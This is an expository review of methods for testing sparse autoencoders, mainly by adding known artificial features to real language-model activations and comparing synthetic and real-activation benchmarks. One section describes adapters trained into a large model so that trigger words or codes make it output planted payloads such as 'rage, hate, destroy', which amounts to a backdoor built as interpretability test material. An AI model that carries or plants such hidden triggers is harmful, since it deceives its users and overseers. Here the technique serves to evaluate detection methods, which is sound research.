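# Testing sparse autoencoders by planting known features in real language-model activations

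## Known features, real activations and the test that combines them

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, to split the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts a person can interpret. They hope these parts correspond to the model's own features, meaning properties of the text that the model represents, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. It is hard to establish whether an SAE finds these features because nobody has an independent list of the features in a real model. One way to investigate is a hybrid test, in which the experimenter adds artificial features whose details are fully known to signals recorded from a real model, trains an SAE on the mixture, and counts how many of the artificial features appear among the parts it learned.

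### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces one vector of numbers per token, called an *activation*. In Pythia-160m, a small, openly available language model, each activation has 768 entries. An SAE is trained on a large collection of these vectors, without the text they came from.

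A *feature* is a property of the input that a model is usually hypothesized to represent as a direction in activation space. "Property" is a loose term, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The first is too broad, because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car". The second excludes anything a model has discovered but people have not. Elhage and colleagues used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

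For testing purposes the geometry matters more than the definition. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present to degree sᵢ, the contributions add up:

x = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may represent far more features than that by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. This is called *superposition*, and it works when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it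 kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature active at 1.0 looks like its neighbour active at 0.31. With more dimensions, the interference between pairs can be much smaller. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap among d unit directions in m dimensions. For ten thousand directions in 768 dimensions, averaging the bound over all pairs gives a typical cosine of about 0.035. Any one pair barely interferes, but the interference from several active features can still add up to a noticeable disturbance.

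### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors of offsets, all learned during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the list is a *latent*, which has a value fᵢ for every token. When a latent is active, it adds fᵢ times its *decoder direction*, the corresponding column of D, to the reconstruction. An SAE normally has far more latents than the activations have dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65%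 of the variance in the activations.

The standard training loss has two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L)

Here L is the number of latents. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes latent values towards zero, and the coefficient λ sets its strength. With the formula as written, the SAE can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Other designs hold every decoder direction at length one.

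The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with the *TopK* encoder, which keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.7 and 0.9 become 2.1, 0, 1.7 and 0. The loss is then reconstruction error alone, and the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly.

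Both losses favour dictionaries that reconstruct activations from few pieces, but neither refers to features. Researchers have to assume that these pieces are the ones the model uses.

### The missing list

A trained network's weights don't come with a list of its feature directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts this with compressed sensing, in which one recovers sparse coefficients from few measurements using a known dictionary. An SAE has to infer both the dictionary and the coefficients. The number of features is also unknown, and the number of latents doesn't reveal it because the experimenter chooses that number.

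There is some theoretical support for the idea that an SAE has a right answer to find. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied representations that are exact sums of at most K features each, under conditions that keep the features distinguishable. They proved that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for at least one input. So if a model's activations have this form, an SAE can be right or wrong about the true dictionary. Peng and colleagues say that their theorem assumes this form and does not prove that such features exist. They also ask how anyone with a learned dictionary would know that it was the true one.

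Researchers have therefore relied on substitutes, none of which is conclusive. The obvious one is reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, and we would learn nothing from it. They also checked whether individual latents could predict the labels in 61 classification tasks, but warned that this depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, proposed comparing SAEs on a specific task with dictionaries built from concepts already known to matter for it. This gives a firmer standard but limits the comparison to those concepts.

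SAEs can also score well on such measures without being fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held some of an SAE's weights at or near random values. SAEs trained this way scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Templeton and colleagues said they had no gold-standard way to assess a dictionary.

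Artificial data removes this difficulty because the experimenter knows the true features. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture published an early demonstration in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The report describes toy activations made from known directions, and a score that compares each true direction with the most similar decoder direction. The SAE recovered the directions when the sparsity penalty was suitable, but when the penalty was too weak it recovered them badly while still reconstructing the data well. Conjecture then moved to a small language model, where it could no longer compute the score because it had no known true directions to compare with.

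### Planting features in real activations

The hybrid test supplies a list for part of the data. Its defining equation is

x′ = h + Σⱼ zⱼaⱼvⱼ

where h is a *host activation*, recorded from a real model. Each j is a *planted feature*. Its direction vⱼ is a vector of length one, zⱼ equals 1 on tokens where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere, and aⱼ is its *strength*, the length of the vector it adds when it fires. The share of tokens with zⱼ = 1 is its *firing rate*. The experimenter sets and stores all of these. The SAE receives only x′.

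The method of summing known directions comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of fully synthetic activations. *SynthSAEBench* then adds a constant vector to the sum. The hybrid version instead adds a real activation, which is different for every token.

A two-dimensional example shows what difference that makes. It has one planted feature with direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, so the feature adds (1.2, 1.6) whenever it fires. The three host activations below are invented. "Along v" means the dot product with v, which is how much of the vector lies in the planted direction.

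| Token | Host h | z | Mixture x′ | h along v | x′ along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.0, 1.0) | 1 | (4.2, 2.6) | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| B | (−1.0, 2.0) | 0 | (−1.0, 2.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (0.5, −2.0) | 1 | (1.7, −0.4) | −1.3 | 0.7 |

The planted feature fires on A and C but not on B. The activation at B still has a larger component along v than the one at C, because the host activation at B happens to point partly along v and the one at C points against it. A latent that measured activations along v would therefore misclassify at least one of the tokens at any threshold.

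The SAE can avoid this problem because its encoder need not measure along the direction in which its decoder writes. Suppose the latent's encoder weights are (1, 0) and its offsets are zero, so that it measures only the first coordinate. Its values are then 4.2 on A, 0 on B and 1.7 on C. It fires on exactly the right tokens, A and C, although its value should be 2 on both, and its decoder direction can still be v. A real dataset may be harder to separate than these three tokens, but the example shows that the best encoder depends on the host data as well as on the planted direction. It also shows why *recovery* has to require a single latent whose decoder direction matches the planted direction and whose firing matches the recorded pattern, each by a threshold stated in advance. Peng and colleagues define direction recovery and activation recovery separately for the same reason.

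The experimenter has a *partial ground truth*. If the linear hypothesis is right, h is an unknown sum of natural features, and x′ is h plus a known sum of planted features. The experimenter can therefore count exactly how many planted features the SAE recovered, but not how many latents are spurious, because a latent that matches no planted feature may be a natural feature, a blend of several, or an accident of training.

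A latent matched to a planted feature may fire on a token where z = 0. This counts as an error by the record, but the host activation may contain a natural feature that points in nearly the same direction, in which case the latent has responded to something real. The experimenter has both h and x′, so they can help resolve this ambiguity by running the same trained SAE on a token with and without the planted feature and seeing exactly what changed.

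### A running example and the choices it requires

The example used from here on has 768-dimensional host activations whose lengths (norms) have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say these values match layer 10 of Pythia-160m.

A planted feature of strength 5, added at right angles to an activation of length 28, increases its length to √(28² + 5²), or about 28.4. That increase is far smaller than the ordinary variation in length from token to token, so length alone would not reveal the feature. If the host activations were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, their typical size along any single direction would be about 1, and a feature of strength 5 would stand out clearly along its own direction. But real activations may not be spread evenly, and strong variation along that direction could make the same feature hard to detect.

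Someone building the test has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

1. Where to add the feature. The simplest place is a file of stored activations; the alternatives are the running model, its weights and its text.
2. Which directions to use, and how close they may lie to one another and to the directions in which the host data vary most.
3. How often each feature fires, and whether it fires at random, together with other planted features, or in step with something in the text.
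4. How strong the features are. The range should include some that the SAE will miss, so that the test can locate a *detection limit*, the strength above which the SAE recovers a stated share of planted features at a given firing rate.
5. How many latents the SAE has, how many may be active at once, and how much data it trains on. Planted and natural features compete for the same latents.
6. What counts as recovery. The thresholds for direction and firing pattern need fixing before anyone looks at the results.
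7. What to compare with. One candidate is a *surrogate background*, meaning artificial host data that keep some statistics of the real activations and destroy others.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have added known sparse features to recorded language-model activations and then trained an SAE on the result. The closest study is probably *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which takes its "true" directions from an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-3-270M but simulates every activation from them rather than using recorded ones. The designs for the running example are therefore proposals, and its numbers are calculations that no experiment has yet checked.

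## What purely synthetic and purely natural tests leave unanswered

A hybrid test takes more work than a fully synthetic test or a benchmark run on recorded activations, so it is worth checking whether one of those would answer the question.

### Fully synthetic data

Korznikov and colleagues, whose random-weight SAEs scored so well on interpretability, also ran an experiment on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The features fired independently. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data. They compared TopK with three other types:

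- BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents only on average, over a batch of tokens.
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets smaller values to zero.
- Matryoshka, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

When every feature fired on one activation in 160, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three SAE types recovered almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK decoder direction. Yet the three types that failed to recover the features still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then varied the firing rates from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail seen in practice. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all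 of them among the most frequent.

This is strong evidence that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features, but it is weaker evidence about language models, whose features are unlikely to fire independently.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once, and their firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child feature ("golden retriever") can fire only if its parent ("dog") does, and siblings never fire together. Some features are also weakly correlated, so they tend to fire together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

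Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score how well a latent's firing matches a feature using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. Matryoshka, the best of five SAE types, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features and the SAEs fail to extract it. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the features were squeezed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstructions improved while their recovery got worse.

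Even when the true features are known, researchers have ranked SAEs differently. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents and measured the average cosine between each true direction and the closest decoder direction. TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka 0.31, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested plain TopK, but they had ranked Matryoshka above both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two groups used different scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka training to reduce the number of latents that never fire. A hybrid test could lead to the same kind of disagreement, since researchers would still have to choose how to train and score the SAEs.

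### What a pass or a failure on synthetic data implies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. The linear representation hypothesis holds by construction in SynthSAEBench, though it may hold only roughly in a real model. They argue that an SAE that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. They also note that people often blame SAE failures on the hypothesis being inexact, which cannot explain a failure on SynthSAEBench.

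The argument that an SAE design that fails on synthetic data will also fail on real data assumes that the synthetic data is easier in every respect that matters to the SAE. Exact linearity makes it easier in only one respect, and overlap between features may make it harder. On average, a SynthSAEBench feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that this average would be below 0.1 even for ten trillion random directions in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions. An SAE that fails on SynthSAEBench because of overlap might therefore do better on a wide model. This objection is weaker for Pythia-160m, which itself has only 768 dimensions. A failure on synthetic data is still a good reason to distrust an SAE design, particularly if its cause would also be present in the real model, but it doesn't prove that the design would fail there.

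But SynthSAEBench is too easy on rare features. Its rarest feature fires on 0.05% of samples, or about 100,000 of the recommended 200 million training samples. About half of the features in the uneven experiment by Korznikov and colleagues fired less often than 0.05%. An SAE could therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss most of the features in a long tail.

Passing a synthetic test is harder to interpret than failing one, because recovery depends heavily on how the experimenter generates the data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations under 16 settings, varying the number of features and how unevenly they fired. They matched TopK decoder directions one-to-one with the true directions. When features fired evenly, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.98 with about 3,000 features and 0.18 with about 12,000.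 They say it is unclear which setting best reflects real activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also concede that, for their own benchmark, they do not know the right number of features for a language model, or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy or overlap. Some real features may not be single directions, and there may be "unknown unknowns" they have not thought to model. They recommend developing SAE designs on synthetic data and then validating them on language-model benchmarks. They do not discuss mixing synthetic features into real activations, which would preserve the background's unknown properties without anyone having to choose them.

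### Benchmarks on real activations

The language-model benchmark they have in mind is SAEBench, a suite of measures that stand in for the missing list of features. Examples include:

- *Sparse probing*, which tests how well a handful of latents can predict a concept such as a person's profession.
- *Automated interpretability*, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires.
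- *RAVEL*, which tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which removes the latents most closely tied to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR), which starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the experimenter removes the latents tied to gender.

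*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures. Part of the audit used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin could compare each measure with true recovery. It also included a perfect "oracle" dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent true features. The oracle scored lower on SCR, at its standard setting, than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP had almost no correlation with the recovery of directions (−0.03). On real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, both measures could fall as training went on.

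Sparse probing did better, with a rank correlation with direction recovery of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAE could be expected to represent. But it stops distinguishing between SAEs when accuracy is close to its maximum. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every SAE predicted single features with over 99% accuracy, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way because both need features that have a meaning in natural language, and synthetic features don't.

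This evidence is partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defended the realism of SynthSAEBench partly by showing that it reproduces SAEBench results, such as the good scores of Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin then used SynthSAEBench to judge which SAEBench measures to trust. The two benchmarks could agree and both be wrong about real features. When Chanin changed the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with true recovery varied between 0.90 and −0.10, so his verdict on SCR, at least, depends on details that nobody knows how to set. The decline of SCR and TPP during training on Gemma is a more convincing reason to avoid them, because it doesn't depend on a synthetic model.

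Comparisons with random weights also show that a high score on sparse probing or RAVEL is weak evidence that any particular latent is right. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They could still have learned a good deal about the features, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. When the decoder directions stayed entirely random, the RAVEL score fell to 0.55, but sparse probing fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Across all the comparisons tested for significance, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so both measures do respond to learning.

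One could also train the same SAE several times and see whether it learns the same dictionary. Choi and colleagues found that in their synthetic settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. The check is promising because it needs no labels, but its link to recovery comes from synthetic data, and several runs could agree on the same mistake.

### Supervised features as a stand-in

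For their comparison of SAEs with dictionaries built from known concepts, Makelov and colleagues used sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names, and leave GPT-2 Small to supply the other. They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the names first appear. For each value of each attribute they computed a vector, so that

activation ≈ average activation + vector for the repeated name + vector for the other name + vector for the order

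Makelov and colleagues then tested whether these approximations could replace the real activations without harming the model's performance, whether swapping vectors changed the model's answer as expected, and whether the features had clear meanings. The supervised vectors did well on all three tests. The SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model. They also observed *feature occlusion*, in which an SAE learns the stronger of two relevant attributes and misses the other, even when the difference in strength is slight, and they reproduced it in toy models. Someone planting features could test for occlusion directly by setting the strength of each feature.

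Their method relied on earlier research into how GPT-2 Small performs this task. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for where in a model the attributes matter, and applied the method to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. When Gemma had to continue an earlier pattern of names, supervised vectors produced the intended change in over 80% of cases. For the edits that Venhoff and colleagues highlight, changing 16 SAE latents did so in 40–50% of cases.

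Venhoff and colleagues call their supervised features approximate ground truth. The vectors are evidently good enough for the task, but this doesn't show that the model divides the information the same way. Suppose the model has one feature for "John, named first" and another for "John, named second". An SAE that found exactly these would match neither the name vector nor the order vector. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their control test lets the experimenter change any combination of latents, whatever they mean. This makes the test fairer, but it then measures how useful a dictionary is for controlling the model, not whether the dictionary contains the true features.

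### Choosing between the tests

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four things people want from an SAE: recovery of a specified structure, latents with clear meanings, a faithful account of what the model computes, and usefulness for a task. Success at one does not imply success at the others. The available tests differ in which of these they can measure.

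| What to score | Fully synthetic | Real activations | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Exact for every feature | Only against directions estimated from labels | Exact for planted features |
| Recall | Exact for every feature | Only for labelled concepts | Exact for planted features |
| Precision | Exact for every feature | Only for labelled concepts | Exact by the record, but an apparent error may be a response to a natural feature |
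| Number of spurious latents | Can be counted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Usefulness to the model | Not applicable, as there is no model | Measurable by changing latents | Not measurable for features planted in stored activations |

A fully synthetic test is enough to check new training code or screen out SAE designs that fail even under favourable conditions. It is also better for studying the effect of one property, such as hierarchy, because the experimenter can change that property and hold everything else fixed. For someone who wants to use an SAE for a particular task, the natural test is to try it on that task and compare the results with those of a simple classifier on the raw activations. Planting features would add little for any of these purposes.

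The hybrid test is meant to show what an SAE can detect in a particular model's activations. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for a latent that responds to some rare property of the text and finds none. Either the model doesn't represent the property or the SAE has missed it. A synthetic benchmark can't distinguish these cases because its background activations don't come from the model, and SAEBench can't because it mostly measures common concepts. In the running example, the researcher could plant features of strength 5 that fire on one token in 10,000. If the SAE recovers nearly all of them, its failure to find the natural feature is some evidence that the model has no such feature, at least none of similar strength and frequency. If it recovers only a tenth of them, the failed search is very weak evidence. Either conclusion depends on how closely the planted features resemble natural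 ones.

The dispute over TopK is also unresolved. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's superior recovery was an artefact of their simplified data, because on Gemma a TopK SAE scored about as well with partly random weights as with full training. But they had also argued that these scores cannot show whether an SAE has learned real features, so the scores cannot show that TopK lost its advantage either. Planting the same features in Gemma activations and training TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the mixture would directly test whether TopK keeps its advantage. Researchers could also run sparse probing on those SAEs and see whether the results track recovery of the planted features, which would check the benchmark without relying on a synthetic background.

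## Where to plant the feature: stored activations, the running model, its weights or its text

The simplest way to plant a feature is to add a vector to saved activations after the model has finished running. The experimenter can also add the vector while the model runs, train the feature into the model's weights, or produce it by changing the input text. More realistic methods give the experimenter less exact knowledge of the feature. With saved activations, the experimenter knows the feature's direction exactly, but the model never processes the added vector. If the text is changed instead, the whole model processes the change, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which direction will represent it.

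### Adding the vector to stored activations

For the running example, the procedure would be:

1. Run Pythia-160m over a large body of text and save the layer-10 activation for every token, along with the text.
2. Choose the direction, firing pattern and strength of each planted feature, and save those too.
3. For each token, add the vectors of all the planted features that fire on it.
4. Train the SAE on the sums.
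5. Score the SAE on held-out tokens, keeping the activation with and without the planted features for each.

Adding the feature to stored activations takes little compute. The experimenter runs the model only once and saves the activations. At two bytes per number, 200 million activations of 768 entries take up about 307 GB. The same file can be used with any number of directions, firing rates and strengths, because the additions take almost no time and can happen while the SAE's data is loading.

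Rescaling could make the record of planted strengths wrong. Some training code divides each activation by its own length before the SAE receives it. Suppose the experimenter has already added a feature of strength 5 at right angles to the host activation. After rescaling, its strength will be about 0.21 if the host has length 23, but 0.15 if the host has length 33. Those lengths are one standard deviation below and above the mean in the running example. Because the feature's strength would then vary between tokens, the experimenter should either plant it after rescaling or record the rescaled strength for each token.

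With that precaution, the experimenter knows the feature's direction, firing pattern and strength exactly. But they have to assume that a natural feature would also appear as a vector added to everything else. They also can't learn whether the model could use the planted feature, since no layer processes it.

Further searches found no published example of this procedure, though one may exist under another name. The closest match is the simulation in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, which uses a subset of an SAE's decoder directions in which every pair has a cosine below 0.2. Each direction fires independently on 20% of samples, far more often than most features are thought to fire.

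Chanin says that computing an SAE's true quality is "only possible on synthetic models". That is right if it requires a complete list of the model's features. Planting features in stored activations makes it possible to test an SAE on real activations, but only for the planted features. This requires only the five steps above, and the lack of a published example probably isn't due to a technical obstacle.

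### Adding the vector while the model runs

Researchers routinely change a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations as it runs, a technique called activation steering. To use it for a hybrid test, the experimenter adds the planted vector at a chosen layer, on the tokens where the feature should fire, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered activations.

In most language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it received. If F(h) is the update that the next layer computes from h, then planting a feature of strength a and direction v changes that layer's result by

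av + [F(h + av) − F(h)]

The first part is the planted vector, which passes through unchanged. The part in brackets is the layer's response to it, which depends on h and so differs for every token. The planted direction is therefore exact only at the point of insertion.

Suppose the experimenter plants a feature with direction v and strength 5 at layer 6 of Pythia-160m and trains the SAE at layer 10. If the layers in between add a response of length 3 at right angles to v, the total change has length √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8, and a cosine of 0.86 with v. If the response points the same way on every token, the SAE should learn the tilted direction, and scoring it against v would be unfair. If the response varies, no single direction is correct. The experimenter can find out which is the case by running the same text with and without the planted vector and subtracting the layer-10 activations,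 which gives the exact change on each token.

A vector planted on one token can also alter the activations of later tokens on which the feature never fired, because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. An SAE latent that responds to those later tokens might be detecting a real effect of the planted feature, even though the feature's recorded value there is z = 0.

If the SAE is trained at the layer where the vector is added, adding it while the model runs produces the same training data as adding it to stored activations. For a fixed text, the insertion affects only later layers. Running the model is therefore worth the extra compute only when the question concerns those layers. Each new direction, firing pattern or strength then requires another pass through the model.

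An SAE trained end to end has to preserve the model's final output, so it might leave out a planted vector that has little effect on that output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar case, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while a version trained to preserve the output and later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. One would need to run the model to tell whether an end-to-end SAE left out a planted vector for this reason or failed to detect it.

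A planted vector will probably sometimes have little effect on the model. Stefan Heimersheim, in an interim report for Apollo Research, found that small movements along a feature direction hardly affect the model's output. The model may also process artificial activations abnormally. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), a simple test based on how activations grow in length almost perfectly separated natural from synthetic ones at most of the layers reported. Experimenters should therefore measure a planted vector's effect on later layers, but finding no effect wouldn't show that an SAE had missed anything.

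### Training the feature into the weights

A feature that a model has learned to produce and use is more realistic than one the experimenter adds by hand. In 2024 Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers that implement known algorithms. They ran a transformer on two inputs, copied one component's activation from one run into the other, and trained the transformer to give the answer the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable were copied in the same way. They also trained components outside the intended circuit not to affect the answer. They called these models semi-synthetic because the experimenter chooses the algorithm but ordinary training determines the weights.

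InterpBench specifies which components carry which variable, but not the direction that represents a variable inside a component. It is therefore better suited to testing methods that look for circuits than to testing whether an SAE recovers a direction. Its models are also much simpler than a language model trained on ordinary text.

#### Adapters with known vectors

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, came closer to planting a known direction in a large model. They trained a tool that takes a direction in activation space and writes text that should strongly activate that direction. To test the tool, they trained 48 adapters for Qwen3.6-27B, each a small set of extra weights added to the model while its own weights stay fixed.

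Each adapter was trained to make the model produce a payload after a trigger. In 32 adapters the trigger was an ordinary word, so that a sentence ending in "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy". In the other 16 it was a three-digit code, such as 864 for "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom". The training data included ordinary sentences and wrong triggers, so that each adapter would learn to respond only to its own trigger. On held-out prompts, the word adapters fired 97.7% of the time and the code adapters 95.3%. The word adapters also fired on 2.0% of control sentences, and the code adapters fired on 0.1% of other codes and 4.5% of near-miss codes.

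An adapter consisted of a read vector r with 5,120 entries and a write vector w with 17,408. It acted within layer 42, where it changed the activation by

(r · x) M(g(x) ⊙ w)

Here x is the input to the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The dot product r · x determines how strongly the adapter acts. The original model computes the gates g(x), ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and M is an existing matrix that turns the result into a change in the 5,120-dimensional activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took Mw as the write direction.

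They gave the tool each read direction, each write direction, and the average difference between activations with and without the adapter on eight trigger prompts. For each direction, the tool wrote 16 short texts, and they counted how many contained a word from the trigger or payload. For comparison, they searched 10 million passages for the 16 whose activations best matched the direction. They searched this many passages for only the first 16 word adapters.

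| Direction supplied | Target | Word triggers: tool | Word triggers: search | Code triggers: tool | Code triggers: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Trigger | 69% | 49% | 0% | 5% |
| Write | Payload | 85% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Activation change, layer 42 | Payload | 89% | 16% | 21% | 1% |
| Activation change, layer 50 | Payload | 73% | Not run | 21% | Not run |
| Activation change, layer 62 | Payload | 73% | Not run | 18% | Not run |

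For 29 of the 32 word adapters, at least half of the 16 texts named the payload, and for 22, at least half named the trigger. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the texts with a different adapter's target, the rates were at most 2%, and random directions gave 0%, so the vectors do carry information about the features. But the rates for the actual targets are upper bounds, because the choice of sign relied on knowing the target. Reversing the signs of both r and w leaves an adapter unchanged, so they tried both signs and kept the one that better named the target. If they had chosen the sign that best named the payload, the read vectors of the word adapters would have scored 43% instead of 69%.

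These percentages measure how well a tool describes a direction it is given. An SAE would have to find the direction first, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't test whether one could. To test this with their adapters, one could run the altered model on ordinary text, train an SAE on the activations, and compare the SAE's latents with the adapter's vectors. This approach has a few problems.

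The main problem is that the write direction, Mw, differs from the direction in which the adapter actually changes the activations. Because of the gates, the activation change at layer 42 had an average cosine of 0.63 with Mw, or an angle of about 51 degrees. A latent that matched the actual change perfectly would therefore fail a test that required a cosine of 0.8 with Mw. It would be better to use the measured change as the target, but the experimenter then has to estimate it from examples.

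It is also hard to say when the feature fires. The adapter has no threshold, so r · x will be close to zero on many tokens but exactly zero on hardly any. The experimenter can compute r · x for every token, but has to decide which values count as "active".

A vector also may not represent what the experimenter intended. In an earlier run, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained the first 16 word adapters on a shared sentence pattern, and the read vectors often represented the payload instead of the trigger. They got better results when each trigger had sentences from its own subject area, but the payload still appeared in 20% of the texts written from the new read vectors. The adapter for "satchel" fired on all its held-out triggers, but the tool could not identify its trigger from the read vector or its payload from the write vector.

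Putting the adapter on M itself, after the gates, might stop the direction from shifting. If the experimenter fixes a direction v in advance and trains only the part that controls how strongly v is written, every change at that layer will lie along v. The feature would then have a direction set by the experimenter and a firing pattern learned by the model. The direction would still be exact only at that layer, and training might fail if v is a poor direction for producing the behaviour.

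The amount of training needed to plant features in the weights would also be a problem. Mapping a detection limit with 10 strengths, five firing rates and 20 features for each combination takes 1,000 planted features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each trigger. They had earlier tried to teach 17 behaviours to a single larger adapter, but it learned only seven.

#### How the training method affects the result

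When researchers train a feature into a model, they usually don't know its vector. They choose a behaviour, train the model to exhibit it, and see whether an interpretability method can find it. Such a model is called a *model organism*. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses model organisms to test a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE trained on two models at once, here the original and the fine-tuned one. It picks the three latents that most clearly belong to the fine-tuned model alone, adds or subtracts their decoder directions while the model runs on unrelated text, and checks whether the trained behaviour appears or disappears. If so, the latent is connected with the behaviour. But other directions might have the same effect, so the test can't establish that the latent has the right direction.

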